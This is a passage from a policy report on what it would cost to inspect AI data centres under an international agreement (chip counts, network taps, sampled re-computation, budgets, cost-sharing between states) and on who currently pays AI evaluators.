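Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* recounts that the tribunal set aside his dismissal in July 2003 and awarded him damages. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify such a dismissal but found that Bustani had not been able to defend himself before an independent body. The members had appointed his successor a year before the ruling. An independent hearing would protect the head of an inspectorate only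 if it took place before the vote on dismissal.

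## What inspecting and monitoring AI computing would cost

No inspectorate checks AI data centres yet, so there are no accounts of what the work costs. Researchers have published cost estimates for some of the equipment, but very little on staff.

An AI agreement might limit the size of training runs or require developers to test new models before releasing them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. At that scale, inspectors need to know where the chips are, what the large data centres do with them, and whether a state has hidden others. Much of the cost comes from satisfying both the data centres' owners and the inspectors. The owners don't want a rival government to see their models or their customers' data, and the inspectors can't trust the owners' machines to report accurately.

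### Counting and locating chips

The simplest method needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that states register their AI chips, inspectors check a random sample on site, and cameras show whether anyone moves the chips afterwards. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but millions of older chips are already in use without any central record.

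If a share p of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of a site's chips are missing, 300 checks give inspectors a 95 percent chance of noticing, whether the site has 20,000 chips or 200,000. But 1 percent of 200,000 is 2,000 chips. To have the same chance of noticing that 200 are gone from the larger site, inspectors need about 3,000 checks. At five minutes each, those checks take 250 hours, or roughly a week for a team of six.

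Resident inspectors cost more. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, and one person working 220 eight-hour days covers 1,760, so each post needs five people. The thirty residents each side kept at the other's missile factory under the INF Treaty could staff six posts around the clock.

Chips can also help to show where they are. A server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply, which can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an earlier estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Some existing chips, such as Nvidia's H100, could already send these replies. But anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can make another machine reply in its place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could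 withstand a government's attempts to extract it. They expected more secure chips to take at least two years. A separate device, sealed in an enclosure with an existing chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

A more ambitious idea is to build a meter into the chip that counts its calculations. One design uses 10,000 small circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the number in an H100. The main drawback is delay. Ansari reports an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the meter and another four years before enough chips have it, because it can't be added to chips already in use.

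### Recording network traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, and engineers can add one to an existing site. The tap sends inspectors only hashes, which are short codes that identify the data without revealing it. The owner keeps the data and must produce a copy that matches the hashes if inspectors ask.

Cankaya, in *Research Note*, last updated in April 2026, prices taps for a site with 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. His model is Colossus 1, a data centre that the company xAI built for about $9.3 billion. Recording everything that enters or leaves the site would take about 150 processors and 300 optical transceivers:

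150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

That is about 0.01 percent of the cost of the site, and it allows for a hundred times the traffic he calculated.

The networks inside the building carry far more data. The parts Cankaya lists for monitoring storage traffic cost $35,000 to $60,000 per 256-GPU unit, or 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the unit's $12 million cost. Some sites would also have to replace transceivers, at about $40,000 per unit. Traffic between the GPUs is too heavy to record in full, so his device would pick cables at random and record about 0.01 percent of the traffic. This would add 0.2 percent to the site's cost at the highest level of the network and up to 1.5 percent at lower levels. The GPUs inside many newer racks communicate over copper, which inspectors can't tap without the manufacturer's help.

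Taps could also slow a data centre down or make it less reliable. An optical tap diverts some of the light in the cable, and Cankaya expects even a small loss of light to raise the failure rate measurably. He has no measurements from a working AI cluster with taps installed.

Another option is to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange. Large-scale training needs much more of this traffic than inference (running a finished model for users). MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments showing that such limits affect training and inference differently. Inspectors would learn less from these limits than from taps, but the equipment would be simpler.

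Power use and similar signals can also distinguish training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that were 95 percent accurate across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners who try to disguise their work.

### Re-running a sample of past work

Hashes prove only that the owner hasn't changed the data. To check that a declared calculation took place, inspectors can repeat it on machines they trust. Repeating 1 percent of the work takes about 1 percent of the computing, or 2,000 GPUs and about $93 million at a site like Colossus 1.

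Repeating the work could take three times as much hardware under the design in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The owner, the inspecting side and a third party each have a cluster they trust. All three clusters repeat the same work, and the results are released only if they match. Repeating 1 percent of the work would then need 6,000 GPUs, at $279 million.

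But inspectors probably don't need to repeat 1 percent of the work. As with counting chips, their confidence depends on how many checks they make, not on the share of the work they repeat. Cankaya suggests that the checking facility might fit in three server racks. If each rack holds 72 GPUs, the three cost about $10 million.

His example site handles 17 billion requests a day, or 85,000 per GPU. Even if re-running a request took a thousand times as long as the original work, 72 GPUs could check about 6,100 requests a day. If every result matched its record, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.05 percent of the records were false. That is the work of about 100 GPUs, far below the thousands that Baker and colleagues worry about. The calculation assumes that a check always exposes a false record.

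Training is harder to sample because each step is so large. Suppose one step occupies 100,000 GPUs for ten seconds. A rack of 72 GPUs would need almost four hours to repeat that step, and 300 such checks would take seven weeks. Inspectors would have to repeat small parts of each step instead.

Cryptography may eventually remove the need for trusted clusters. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. Researchers needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that 1,000 GPUs could produce about 10,800 proofs a day for a model a hundred times larger.

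### Looking for hidden data centres

A search for undeclared sites would combine satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, news reports and inspections of suspect buildings, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Scher and Thiergart think a search might find sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would rely mainly on tracking the chips, because a state can hide smaller numbers among ordinary computers. Intelligence agencies would do much of the searching, so part of the cost would not appear in an inspectorate's accounts.

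### How reliable the figures are

| Method | Figure | Status | Works with existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, resident inspectors | No price | No figure | Yes |
| Location checks by software | Under $1 million over several years | Estimated | Some, with doubtful security |
| Meter inside the chip | Under 1% of chip area; about 5–8 years until widespread | Estimated | No |
| Taps at the edge of the site | 0.01% of site cost | Estimated | Yes |
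| Taps on storage networks | 0.3–0.5%, more with new transceivers | Estimated | Yes |
| Taps between GPUs | 0.2–1.5% | Estimated | Yes, except most copper links |
| Enclosures and sensors | Under 1% | Estimated | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model | Measured | Yes |
| Performance loss from taps | No measurement | No figure | – |
| Search for hidden sites | No price | No figure | – |

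The enclosures and sensors would stop an owner from sending data around the taps, for instance by radio. Their price covers only the parts and comes from MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*.

Most of these equipment prices therefore come from one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods repeats the institute's warning that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI wants an international agreement, so it has a reason to hope verification is cheap. Cankaya publishes his arithmetic and invites engineers to correct it, but nobody has yet installed the equipment in a real data centre, and actual prices could be several times higher.

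Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but probably could after a few years of intense development work.

### A budget for five data centres

The following budget covers five sites like Colossus 1, which together have a million GPUs and cost $46.5 billion. It spreads the price of all equipment over four years, assuming that owners replace their chips about that often and that the monitoring equipment has to change with them. It budgets $250,000 a year for each employee, close to what UNMOVIC spent per professional on the Iraq inspections. The equipment prices are based on the estimates above, while the figures for staffing, visits, upkeep and downtime are assumptions.

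| Kind of cost | Item | Assumption | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Taps at the edge | $885,000 per site | 1 |
| Capital | Taps on storage networks | 0.4% of site cost | 47 |
| Capital | Taps between GPUs | 0.2% of site cost | 23 |
| Capital | Enclosures and sensors | 1% of site cost | 116 |
| Capital | One trusted cluster per site | Repeats 1% of the work | 116 |
| Standing | Inspectorate staff | 30 residents per site, 100 at headquarters | 63 |
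| Standing | Repairs and electricity | 5% of equipment price a year | 61 |
| Marginal | Visits | 100 at $50,000 each | 5 |
| Operator | Lost computing | 0.5% of capacity | 58 |
| Operator | Escorts and security staff | 20 per site | 25 |
| Total | | | 515 |

The 100 visits include a monthly chip count at each site and 40 trips to places where inspectors suspect hidden chips. Losing 0.5 percent of capacity means losing about 44 hours of computing a year, which would allow a monthly memory wipe of three and a half hours. In a wipe, inspectors fill a machine's memory with random data to show that it holds nothing else.

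The budget does not include development, installation or evidence storage. By Cankaya's traffic estimate, each site would have to store about 6.5 petabytes a day, though most of that data is repetitive formatting that should compress well.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | New total ($ million a year) |
|---|---|
| Three racks per site instead of the 1% cluster | 390 |
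| Three clusters that each repeat 1% | 794 |
| Twice as many inspectorate staff | 577 |
| Lower-level taps between GPUs, at 1.5% of site cost | 696 |
| 2% of computing lost instead of 0.5% | 689 |
| Chips and equipment replaced every three years | 635 |

The rule for re-running work affects the cost most. Its cheapest and most expensive versions differ by about $400 million a year, and negotiators could save most of that by specifying a set number of checks instead of a percentage.

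Downtime matters more to the operators than the budget suggests, because the budget values lost computing at what the machines cost rather than what they could earn. Cankaya assumes that a busy unit of 256 GPUs can earn $100,000 a day. If every lost hour meant lost sales at that rate, losing the same 0.5 percent of computing time would cost about $710 million a year, more than everything else in the budget.

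The number of sites could affect the cost even more. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with around 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. If the same million GPUs were spread over 200 such sites, thirty resident inspectors at each would cost $1.5 billion a year. An inspectorate would have to rely on cameras and occasional visits instead, or governments would have to move the chips into fewer buildings, as Scher and Thiergart recommend.

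### The price of keeping secrets

Protecting trade secrets adds to the cost of monitoring. Inspectors could do without some of the separate clusters and hashing equipment if owners let them read records and code directly. But the 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes giving foreign inspectors access to code as "extremely costly", even without counting equipment. A leak of one leading model could cost its owner more than years of monitoring would.

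Using three trusted clusters instead of one adds $279 million a year if each cluster repeats 1 percent of the work. With three racks per site, all the clusters together cost only $13 million a year in capital. Small samples therefore also make confidentiality affordable, and a small room is easier to guard than a whole data centre.

Owners may pay for some of the protection anyway. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites that could be built with proven technology to protect AI models from foreign governments. An inspectorate could probably use some of the same barriers if it could check them itself.

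### Compared with data centres and existing inspectorates

The equipment in the main budget costs $1.2 billion to buy, or 2.6 percent of what the five data centres cost. Every further $100 billion invested in similar sites would add about $2.6 billion. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a cost below 10 percent of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent. With taps only at the edge and three racks per site, the equipment would cost about 1.1 percent, nearly all of it for enclosures and sensors.

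Monitoring five data centres would cost $432 million a year, excluding the operators' share. That is more than the OPCW, the IAEA and the CTBTO spend on verification combined. The OPCW and the IAEA together plan to spend the equivalent of about $237 million on verification in 2026, and the CTBTO's whole budget is $139 million.

Staff and visits would cost $68 million a year, about half the CTBTO's budget, with visits accounting for just $5 million of that. Staff would make up only about 14 percent of the inspectorate's spending, compared with about three-quarters at the IAEA.

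Most of the money would go on equipment whose working life depends on how long owners keep their chips and networks. If owners replaced these after two years instead of four, the inspectorate's yearly capital cost would double from $303 million to $607 million, even with the same number of sites to inspect.

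## Who could pay for AI verification

In the five-site example, an inspectorate would spend $432 million a year, and the owners of the data centres would lose another $83 million in computing and staff time. The example doesn't specify who would cover these costs, and neither do several proposals for AI inspections.

### What the proposals leave open

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, suggests that rival states could jointly build and guard neutral data centres for sensitive checks. It also calls for several countries to audit monitoring hardware for hidden "backdoors". It reports that expert estimates for hardware-based verification range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The brief does not cover who would pay. States that build a data centre together would presumably share the construction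 cost, but they would still have to agree on the shares and on who pays for electricity and repairs.

Another idea in the brief would impose a cost on private companies and require no treaty budget. AI developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and companies that rent out computing power would check the notification before granting access. The board compares this to the identity checks banks must make. Banks generally pay for those themselves, so computing companies would probably do the same and raise their prices slightly.

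*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Two-party treaties used the states' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors about 47 percent of the time. The paper proposes a new AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with site visits as a backup. It doesn't say who would fund the inspectorate, and the OPCW model doesn't settle the question, because states that possess chemical weapons reimburse the OPCW for inspecting weapons sites, while all members pay for inspecting industry.

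Harack and colleagues say that some AI agreements would need major investment in verification equipment. They think states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal. A joint fund for monitoring equipment would be one such agreement, so states could start it before they settle the harder rules on computing.

### Matching payers to costs

The matches that follow are inferences from the nuclear and chemical record, not terms from any of these proposals.

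Data centre owners are well placed to cover the costs of inspection inside their own buildings, such as escorts and lost computing time. They can often reduce these costs, for instance by scheduling a memory wipe during maintenance. But owners shouldn't choose the inspectors and pay them directly. Polluting plants in Gujarat did both under the old audit system, and their auditors missed or concealed most violations.

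Only chip makers can add a meter or a secure key to a chip, so it makes sense for them to pay for designing one. They could also collect a levy on every chip they sell, as Australia does with uranium producers. If the owners of the five sites replace a million GPUs every four years, they buy 250,000 a year. A levy of $272 per GPU would then cover the inspectorate's $68 million for staff and visits:

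$68 million ÷ 250,000 = $272

That is 0.6 percent of the site's cost per GPU. The levy could repeat the problem with the Iraqi oil formula, which tied the inspectors' income to the oil price rather than their workload. If chip sales halved for a year, revenue from the levy would also halve, but the inspectors would have just as many data centres to monitor.

States that host large data centres could pay for the equipment and visits on their territory, and recover the money from the owners. This risks repeating the OPCW's troubles of 2000–2002, when possessors paid late and destroyed their weapons more slowly than they had forecast. Data centres also open behind schedule, so an inspectorate that based its budget on the owners' construction plans could receive less than it expected. Payment in advance could prevent some of these problems. High charges might also lead developers to rent computing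 in another country.

Collective funding best suits salaries, training and the search for hidden data centres, because no declared site creates the need for that search and every member benefits from it. The risks are arrears and budget freezes, both of which the IAEA has faced. A freeze would hurt an AI inspectorate sooner than a nuclear one, because the computing used to train leading models has grown far faster than the number of nuclear facilities. According to the Scientific Advisory Board's brief, that computing has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.

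In a two-party agreement, each side could pay its own inspectors, as under New START, so they would not need a joint budget. This works less well when one side has much more to inspect. Suppose the United States has 50 large sites, China has ten, and each country makes 20 visits a year. American inspectors can visit every Chinese site twice, while Chinese inspectors can visit at most 40 percent of the American sites. For equal coverage, China would have to pay for 100 visits. The INF Treaty's parties had to rearrange their inspections when the Soviet Union broke up and the two sides no longer matched, and an AI agreement would have that mismatch from the start.

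### Three ways to divide $432 million

The division below covers only the inspectorate's costs and leaves the other $83 million with the owners. It compares three rules:

- **A UN-type scale.** The United States pays 22 percent and China about 20 percent, as they do at the United Nations.
- **Share of AI compute.** Each state pays in proportion to the AI chips on its territory.
- **A mix.** All members share the $124 million for staff, repairs and electricity on the UN scale. Hosts pay the $308 million for equipment and visits in proportion to their compute.

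*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance in March 2025, and China 15 percent. These shares are rough because the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the total, and companies have added a great deal of computing capacity since.

| Rule | United States ($ million) | China ($ million) | All others ($ million) | United States and China together |
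|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-type scale | 95 | 86 | 251 | 42% |
| Share of AI compute | 324 | 65 | 43 | 90% |
| Mix | 258 | 71 | 103 | 76% |

The United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake, would want opposite rules. Under the UN scale, the United States would pay $229 million a year less than under the compute rule, while China would pay $21 million more. Other countries would also object to the UN scale, since they would pay 58 percent of the bill while hosting a tenth of the compute. Japan alone would owe about $30 million, more than twice what it pays for nuclear safeguards.

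What each country owes under the mix depends heavily on whether hosts pay for equipment. A tap or an enclosure adds to the cost of monitoring another data centre, but not to the cost of another visit. If hosts paid only for the visits, which cost $5 million, the United States would owe $98 million and China $86 million, almost the same as under the UN scale.

If the United States paid nothing, the inspectorate would lose 22 percent of its income under the UN scale, close to the shortfall that led the OPCW to plan a suspension of its work in 2026. Under the compute rule it would lose 75 percent, more than a reserve of normal size could cover. Under the mix it would lose 60 percent overall but only 22 percent of the money for staff and upkeep. It could then keep its inspectors and wait to equip the American sites until the bill was paid, though the agreement would have to treat that delay as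 a breach, because otherwise a government could avoid monitoring by not paying.

Newer figures would probably not change this result much. If the American share of compute had fallen to 60 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 25 percent, the United States would pay $259 million and China would pay $108 million under the compute rule. Together they would still pay 85 percent of the total.

Charging by compute also gives states a weak incentive to declare fewer chips. In the example, each declared GPU adds at most $432 a year to a state's bill, which is less than 4 percent of the site's yearly cost per GPU. A state that hid chips would more likely do so to escape the limits on AI than to save money.

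Deciding which state a chip belongs to is harder. A Chinese developer can rent chips located in one foreign country from a company based in another. Charging the country where the chips are located is simplest because inspectors can count them there, but that country may get little of the benefit. It could pass the charge on to the data centre's owner, who would pass it on to the developer.

### Who owns the monitoring devices

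A data centre owner could pay for a network tap that belongs to the inspectorate, or receive one as a gift and own it. Who pays matters less here than who handles the device, because the owner fears that a foreign device will copy its models or shut down its machines, and the inspectorate fears that the owner will alter the device to report false data.

The table is a sketch of how the two sides could divide the work, based on experience at Rokkasho and in the nuclear test monitoring network. It does not describe an existing agreement.

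| Task | To reassure the owner | To reassure the inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | The owner approves the design and dismantles a random sample | The inspectorate orders from the factory and keeps the devices under seal until installation |
| Installing | The owner's technicians do the work | Inspectors watch, then seal the device |
| Authenticating | The owner can read everything the device sends | The inspectorate controls the digital signing keys |
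| Replacing | The old device's memory never leaves the site | Inspectors check the seals before the owner destroys the memory |

Taking devices apart is an affordable way to look for backdoors. Suppose that the inspectorate delivers 200 taps, ten of which contain a hidden transmitter, and that the owner picks 40 at random to dismantle. The chance that at least one of the ten is among them is about:

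1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The two sides then install the other 160. Because they lose 40, they have to buy 25 percent more taps than they use, which would add about $18 million a year in the five-site example. Sampling works only if the owner's engineers can recognise a transmitter. A flaw in the design would be in every tap, so a random sample offers no extra protection against it, and the inspectorate would have to let the owner's experts study the circuit diagrams and software.

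Legal title matters most when the agreement breaks down. As in the test ban network, an owner with title could keep the instruments, and even if the inspectorate held title, it would still need permission to reach them. The inspectorate would therefore do well to own the small parts that contain its keys, and to make the keys useless once someone removes them. The owner could keep the enclosures and cables, which are bulky and contain none of the inspectorate's secrets.

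Replacing monitoring equipment needs its own cost rule, because the owner decides when to change the chips. An inspectorate on a fixed budget couldn't absorb the extra $303 million a year if the owners in the example changed their chips every two years. The agreement could have the inspectorate pay for one set of equipment every four years and the owner pay for any earlier replacement. Owners could still upgrade early, but they would count the new monitoring equipment as part of the price.

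### Who pays AI auditors now

Companies already let outsiders examine their AI systems without a treaty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who would check whether its safety controls work. *US AI accord* (Kumari) notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government, or a single testing method. Without a common auditor, each company will presumably choose and pay its own.

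Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so stricter standards could bring her business. But she warns that if assessments cost too much, smaller developers will go without them.

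Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond the accord's requirements in September by pledging to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to do this, although Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is therefore in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors under the old system, but Anthropic has recognized the problem and has more of its reputation at stake.

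Anthropic has gone further with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, offices and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, for example, needs the company's approval to publish its review of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks.

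Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, would also bar evaluators from doing other significant business with AI companies and from taking payment that depends on their findings. Neither standard forbids a fixed fee from the company under review. Evaluators can also come to depend on a company for offices and computers, as UN inspectors in Iraq depended on others for aircraft and staff.

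On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI will supply the tools and computing for their tests. Apollo's staff time amounts to two person-years, or about $500,000 at the annual $250,000 per employee assumed in the five-site budget.

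OpenAI's control over evidence could matter more than that half-million dollars. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. A purchase would have broken the Forum's rule against evaluators owned by AI companies.

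Both companies choose their own evaluators. They have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. This would make it harder to carry secrets to a rival, but it could leave a small nonprofit with access to only one company, and perhaps with only one source of income.

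Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, quotes Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" A common fund looks affordable. If each of the six companies that signed the accord had a team of six evaluators all year, the 36 people would cost $9 million at $250,000 each, or $1.5 million per company. Even at $1 million per person, each company would pay $6 million. The fund could also assign the teams, so that companies didn't choose their own. Gujarat's experiment combined a common fund and assignment with random re-checks, which an AI fund would also need.

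Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, so auditing there is no longer purely voluntary. A legal duty to have an auditor doesn't by itself remove the conflict of interest if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

### Who would pay for chip location checks

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would make chipmakers responsible for monitoring their chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The approved version did not require companies to track chips' locations, and it let the Commerce Department waive some rules to protect American competitiveness.

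By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, but Congress had not yet passed it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that advanced chips sent abroad would need either location tracking or some way of monitoring the inventory. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and lists periodic audits at the buyer's site as one option. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" visits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

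Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, though the law does not yet require this. The software can show US government auditors where the chips are. Nvidia presumably pays to develop it, and those companies have to install and run it. The US government gets information about chips abroad without employing an inspector for each site.

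Relying on Nvidia's software would be a poor basis for an agreement with China. American chips abroad would report through an American company's software, and China would have no equal view of data centres in the United States. The software could still help count chips if both sides could examine the code and see the results, but Nvidia would then have to answer to more than one government.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

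In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover good practice in testing models before release. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

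Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two presidents promised more cooperation on AI, but *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China had threatened countermeasures.

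A hotline and meetings between officials cost little, and each government can pay its own staff. Inspections would be the first part of such an arrangement to need a rule for dividing the costs.

### Do the nuclear and chemical precedents fit?

A treaty binds governments, but private companies own many of the data centres that inspectors would want to see. The OPCW has dealt with a similar situation for decades, because most of the chemical plants it inspects are also private. Governments passed laws to admit its inspectors, and the OPCW never has to collect money from a company. AI companies are richer than most chemical firms, so a government could recover its costs from them more easily.

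Their wealth is a bigger problem for recruitment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and say that senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If 50 of the 250 inspectorate staff in the five-site budget cost $1 million each instead of $250,000, the payroll would rise by $37.5 million, or 60 percent, but the whole budget would rise by only 9 percent. Members could afford that, though governments that freeze the IAEA's budget might refuse to approve million-dollar salaries. Borrowing engineers from companies or governments would be cheaper but would bring back the divided loyalties of the early Iraq inspections.

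Rapid change is a stronger objection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A cost agreement that listed particular devices would soon be out of date, but one that divided costs by type, such as salaries, visits and site equipment, could last much longer. The OPCW's salary formula dates from 1998 and remained in use despite large changes in its inspectors' work. But a durable formula doesn't provide more money when the equipment changes, so members would also have to let the budget grow with the number of sites.

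Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that AI is harder to classify than sarin, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Nuclear inspectors face a version of this problem with enriched uranium, but they avoid much of it by measuring material and comparing it with declarations rather than judging a government's intentions. Inspectors of AI could likewise count chips and check declared training runs. If an agreement also limited dangerous capabilities, they would need more expert staff, and members would have more findings to dispute.

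A cost rule can do least about the objection that inspections could expose commercial secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that AI companies can admit outsiders, but they chose those outsiders and withheld some information from them. A company that trusts six people from an American nonprofit may still refuse six from a rival government, whoever pays their salaries. Public money could pay for better protection, such as separate trusted machines, and could compensate an owner for a proven leak. That compensation would be hard to insure or budget for, because one stolen model could be worth more than the inspectorate spends in a year.
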